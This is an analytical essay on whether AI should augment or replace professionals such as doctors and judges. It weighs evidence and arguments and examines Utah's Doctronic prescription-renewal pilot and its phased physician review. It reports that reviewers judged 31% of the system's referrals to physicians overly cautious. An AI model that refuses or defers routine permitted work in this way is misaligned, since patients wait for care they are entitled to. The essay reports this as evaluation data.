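The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies comparing how well clinicians and simple formulas predicted outcomes such as who would succeed in training or break parole. The formulas did at least as well in all but one. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in a third to almost half of the studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%.

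Meehl recognised that a professional sometimes knows something important that a formula leaves out. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. In practice, clinicians make such exceptions too often. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) described studies in which clinicians saw a formula's answer and could depart from it. They generally did no better than if they had always followed it, and often did worse. Recent trials of doctors using language models have had similar results.

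Most of these comparisons favoured the formula by giving both sides the same facts, whereas in practice a doctor can examine the patient and ask more questions. Grove and Meehl noted in 1996 that when clinicians outperformed the formula, they usually had information it lacked. Professionals may therefore add more by gathering facts than by weighing them. This advantage is shrinking, because AI systems can now interview patients too.

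### When withholding AI does harm

If an AI system does better alone than with a professional checking it, requiring a professional to decide will harm some patients. For example, a reviewer who lowered a system's accuracy from 99% to 97.3% would add 1,700 errors per 100,000 cases. A hospital would have to justify withholding a drug with a comparable advantage, and it is hard to see why software should be different.

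Richard and Daniel Susskind argue in *The Future of the Professions* (2015) that society lets the professions control certain work in return for expert and trustworthy service, but most people can't afford that service or can't get it when they need it. So the realistic alternative to AI is often no help at all, rather than a good doctor. The Susskinds also reject what they call the "AI fallacy", the belief that a machine can match experts only by thinking as they do.

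The objection holds only where AI's advantage over doctors has been measured on real patients. Much of the evidence for that advantage comes from written cases, and a system that does better on average may still do worse for some groups. But where good measurements show that AI makes better decisions, the argument from better decisions supports replacement, and anyone who still favours augmentation needs another reason.

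### Someone to answer for the decision

The second argument is about responsibility:

1. People harmed by an important decision have a right to an explanation, and to hold someone responsible if there was a fault.
2. Software can't take responsibility.
3. Only the person who makes a decision can fairly answer for it.
4. Therefore a professional has to make the decision.

The third premise is false as stated. The medical director who tested the sepsis alarm, chose where to use it and accepted responsibility can answer for a missed case, even though she never saw the patient. A supplier can owe the family an explanation and compensation. The argument therefore shows that some informed person must be answerable for the system, which is the tracing condition, but not that a professional must decide each case. It still rules out replacement where nobody accepts that role, even if the system almost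 never errs.

### A claim to be judged by a person

Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, people who judge others should themselves be open to the same kind of judgement. A juror could one day be a defendant and has some idea of what prison would mean, but a program can never be in that position. If defendants are entitled to a judge who could change places with them, replacing the judge with a program wrongs them even when it reaches the right result.

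The legal scholar Aziz Huq disagrees. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he finds no convincing basis for a general right to have a person decide, since people can be as biased and as hard to understand as machines. He would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which a defendant facing a harsh judge might well prefer.

Huq is persuasive about decisions that depend on a fact, such as whether someone's income is low enough for a benefit, but less so about a criminal sentence, which expresses the community's condemnation as well as a prediction. The case for a human judge also depends on how that person judges. A judge who spends seconds on a case and signs what the software recommends does not give the defendant what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want.

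In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked two representative samples of Swiss adults how much human control they wanted over seven kinds of decision. Participants chose among four levels, from people deciding alone to AI deciding alone. The first survey had 1,514 participants in early 2022, and the second had 1,488 in mid-2023. ChatGPT came out between the two.

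| | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI "not acceptable at all" | 23% | 30% |
| People should decide alone | 18% | 26% |

Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven scenarios. The two samples contained different people, so the surveys can't show that ChatGPT changed anyone's mind. Baumann and colleagues published the paper in October 2025, but its newer data are more than three years old and come from one country. In 2023, about three-quarters of respondents did not insist on a decision made without AI. That fits augmentation well, but human oversight isn't necessarily effective just because people want it.

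### Keeping the skill to correct errors

The fourth argument is that professionals need to keep practising because every AI system will sometimes fail. When one does, someone has to recognise the failure and do the work, which takes skill that people keep only by using it. If AI decides every case, people will gradually lose the skill needed to correct it.

The premise that professionals have to practise by deciding real cases is weak. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, and a hospital could give its doctors old cases with known answers. A health service might also need only a small group of experts for emergencies. The evidence that routine AI use erodes skill is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed. The argument is stronger for trainees, who still have to acquire the skill and usually do so on the routine cases that AI is most likely to take over.

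Augmentation doesn't guarantee practice either. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, describe an experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 to recommend a brand and write a memo to a chief executive. All had the same task and tools, and nobody told them how to divide the work. They did so in three ways:

- "Cyborgs" (60%) worked with the AI throughout, questioning its answers and asking it to check them.
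- "Centaurs" (14%) decided what to do and how to do it, and used the AI only for particular subtasks.
- "Self-automators" (27%) handed over the whole job and changed little or nothing in the result.

Centaurs chose the right brand most often. Cyborgs wrote memos as persuasive as the centaurs' but sometimes accepted a wrong answer after the AI produced confident arguments for it. According to Candelon and colleagues, centaurs deepened their knowledge of the field, cyborgs learned to work with AI, and self-automators did neither.

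The consultants chose their own style, so the centaurs may have been better analysts to begin with, and there were only about 34 of them. The split is still informative because more than a quarter of the consultants largely replaced themselves with the AI, even though they knew someone was evaluating their work. An employer might not notice, because a self-automator and a cyborg can both submit the AI's final draft unchanged, and a record of edits doesn't show which of them thought about it.

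### Income and power

The fifth argument comes from *The Turing Trap* (2022) by Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford. Workers can demand a share of what they produce because employers need them. Employers still need them when AI extends what they can do, but not when it imitates them. If a few companies own the machines, income and political influence will go to those companies. Brynjolfsson also thinks businesses automate too much, partly because American tax law favours capital over labour.

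Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reply in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that automating one person's work can augment someone else's. London taxi drivers used to spend years memorising the city's streets. Navigation software automated that skill, which hurt the drivers who had it but let many other people earn money by driving. In the same way, software that replaces a specialist's diagnosis could let a nurse treat patients who now wait months for the specialist.

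The reply is a good answer to a general preference for augmentation, because it shows that whether a tool augments or replaces people depends on whose job one looks at. Professions themselves also concentrate income, as the Susskinds' account implies. But the nurse benefits only if licensing rules allow the new work and the employer pays for it. The reply also barely addresses power. A government that needs thousands of officials to carry out a policy must consider that some may refuse, and software that does their work removes that check.

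In November 2026 the leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a much larger transfer of power. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. Axios stood by its report.

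Amodei said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car. The distinction is sensible, but it does not settle how to classify most professional work. For example, a program that sentences one burglar is completing a task, but it would largely be making penal policy if it sentenced every burglar in the country.

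### What better AI would change

The argument that professionals working with AI make better decisions than AI alone weakens most as AI improves, because the professional has fewer errors to catch and more good answers to change for the worse. The argument that augmentation keeps people skilled enough to correct AI failures also weakens, but more slowly. As failures become rarer, there is less need for people who can correct them, but it is also harder for those people to stay in practice.

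The arguments from responsibility and from a human judge do not depend on accuracy. A patient harmed by a one-in-a-million error has as much right to an explanation as any other harmed patient. The argument from power gets stronger as AI improves, because more capable AI can replace more people. Someone who defends augmentation only on grounds of accuracy may have to abandon that position within a few years.

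### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing AI as a replacement for licensed professionals in a decision that the law reserves for them. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask a chatbot from Doctronic to renew a prescription. The pilot is part of a "regulatory sandbox", in which the state agrees not to enforce certain rules against a company for a limited time.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The system may renew a prescription that a licensed clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A commentary in JAMA Health Forum, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), reports 192 permitted drugs, for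 conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription with Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It then either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician, which is a form of deferral. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal back to one. Human review decreases in three phases:

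| Phase | Cases in the original agreement | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5% to 10% |

The state has since made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the office must approve the move to phase two. Doctronic's list also no longer includes butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, or flecainide, which controls heart rhythm.

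These phases can reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If the system made a serious error in 1.2% of renewals, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 250. Sampling in phase three is even less likely to catch errors. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes one serious error per 1,000. Reviewers who read a tenth of the cases would find such an error in only about one month in ten.

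### What the pilot has found so far

About seven months after the launch, physicians still had to approve every renewal the AI system recommended. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they did not agree, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate. The system referred the other 28% of requests to a physician, and reviewers thought 31% of these referrals were overly cautious.

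Out of 1,000 requests, the system would recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would remain in doubt after the second review. The 97% figure favors the system because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had objected, so the second review could only raise the rate of agreement. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent evaluation.

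Doctronic had earlier claimed much closer agreement, saying that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time (Fortune, 2026). That figure comes from a study that Doctronic's founders co-wrote. It measures how often treatment plans aligned in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, not agreement on prescription renewals.

In a similar pilot for psychiatric drugs, run by Legion Health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires agreement between physicians and the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's own pilot, with 91% agreement after one review and 97% after a second, would meet neither threshold. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed with each other. If so, two human doctors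 might also fail the 98% standard. Agreement is therefore a poor substitute for measuring patient outcomes.

The state had little information about that. According to an update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, nobody had reported a serious safety incident in about the first three months. Doctronic itself rated its system's disagreements with the supervising clinicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

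### The critics

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the pilot only after it had started. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, described the state's message in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) as "And no, you don’t have a say in it". In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the program immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused because a physician was still reviewing each decision. The office later set up a joint working group with the board.

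The board's description of a refill may be more demanding than ordinary practice. Doctronic points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) likewise uses the information clinicians usually have as a point of comparison when it considers whether the system should need access to health records. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) objected that the system, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. That objection also applies to a doctor who renews by computer, and the remedy in both cases is to require a recent reading.

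Other critics object to the standard for AI prescribing rather than to the idea. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, does not oppose AI prescribing but thinks it should meet requirements as rigorous as those for doctors. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Fortune that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale.

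The physician named on each renewal is also less accountable than the state suggests. Every renewal goes out under a physician's name and licence, but after phase one that physician may never have seen the request. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tells the public that there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order", yet under the signed agreement the licensing division will not enforce its main conduct rules against a physician who was only the named prescriber and had no contact with the patient. A patient can still sue, and the company has to insure itself or carry malpractice cover.

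Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored the law behind the sandbox, called the principle "doctor, not device" and said the automation would support human judgement rather than replace it, according to Utah Policy's *Utah and Doctronic announce groundbreaking partnership for AI prescription medication renewals*. That describes phase one, but in phase three no physician would consider most renewals, so the automation would replace human judgement in those cases.

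Utah is meanwhile testing AI that issues new prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that prescribes creams and other topical treatments to adults with non-severe acne. A physician approves the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, reviews those of the next 500 daily after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample. The app can choose only from pre-approved treatments. The law professor Sara Gerke noted that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, counts three new pilots that could eventually run without human review.

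### A test for each task

The five arguments apply to some tasks much more than others, so a general rule for or against replacement would be too crude. An organisation can instead ask five questions about a particular task:

- **Value of the check:** has anyone measured whether a professional's review improves the results, after counting the good answers it spoils?
- **Reversibility:** can someone notice a mistake and undo it before it does serious harm?
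- **Contested values:** do people who agree on the facts still disagree about what a good decision would be?
- **Appeal:** can the person affected easily reach someone with the information and power to change the decision?
- **Cost of delay:** what happens to people while they wait for a professional?

Some of the answers override others. If a decision depends mainly on contested values, a person should make it even if the AI system predicts better. The same applies to irreversible decisions without an effective appeal, unless waiting for a person would do more harm, as it would with a missile approaching a ship. For all other decisions, the organisation should compare the measured value of the human check with the delay and expense it causes.

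| | Routine prescription renewal | Criminal sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the check | Partly measured, but not in patients' health | No agreed right answer to measure against |
| Reversibility | Usually good, but poor for some drugs | Poor, since nobody can give back years in prison |
| Contested values | Few | Many |
| Appeal | Patient or pharmacist can ask for a physician | A higher court, often slowly and on limited grounds |
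| Cost of delay | Missed doses | Serious for a defendant in custody, but small beside a long sentence |

Whether a physician should approve each renewal depends on the drug. At two minutes per review, physicians would spend about 24 hours on the 720 recommended renewals and stop about 22, which is a little over an hour for each one stopped. For an allergy tablet, that is probably a poor use of a doctor's time in a state where all but five counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas. The AI system could reasonably decide those renewals alone once the independent evaluation has confirmed the early results. A wrong decision about apixaban, a blood thinner also on Doctronic's list, could lead to a serious bleed or a stroke, so a physician should keep approving its renewals until someone has shown that the check adds nothing. Utah's switch to separate medication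 groups makes it possible to treat the two drugs differently.

Criminal sentencing fails the test mainly because people disagree about values. An algorithm can estimate the chance that someone will reoffend, but no data can settle how to weigh punishment against rehabilitation or mercy. In bail decisions, however, the judge's main task is often to predict what the defendant will do before trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated that an algorithm for bail decisions in New York City could reduce the number of people jailed by up to 42% without increasing crime, so a judge would need a good reason to ignore such a tool.

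In sentencing, the same kind of prediction can inform the judge's decision but should not determine it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court took roughly this position in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it allowed judges to consider a risk score but not to use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Judges pass sentence on behalf of the public, which has a claim to have someone answer for the sentence. A defendant who distrusts the judge might prefer a program, as Huq's argument suggests, but can't waive the public's claim.
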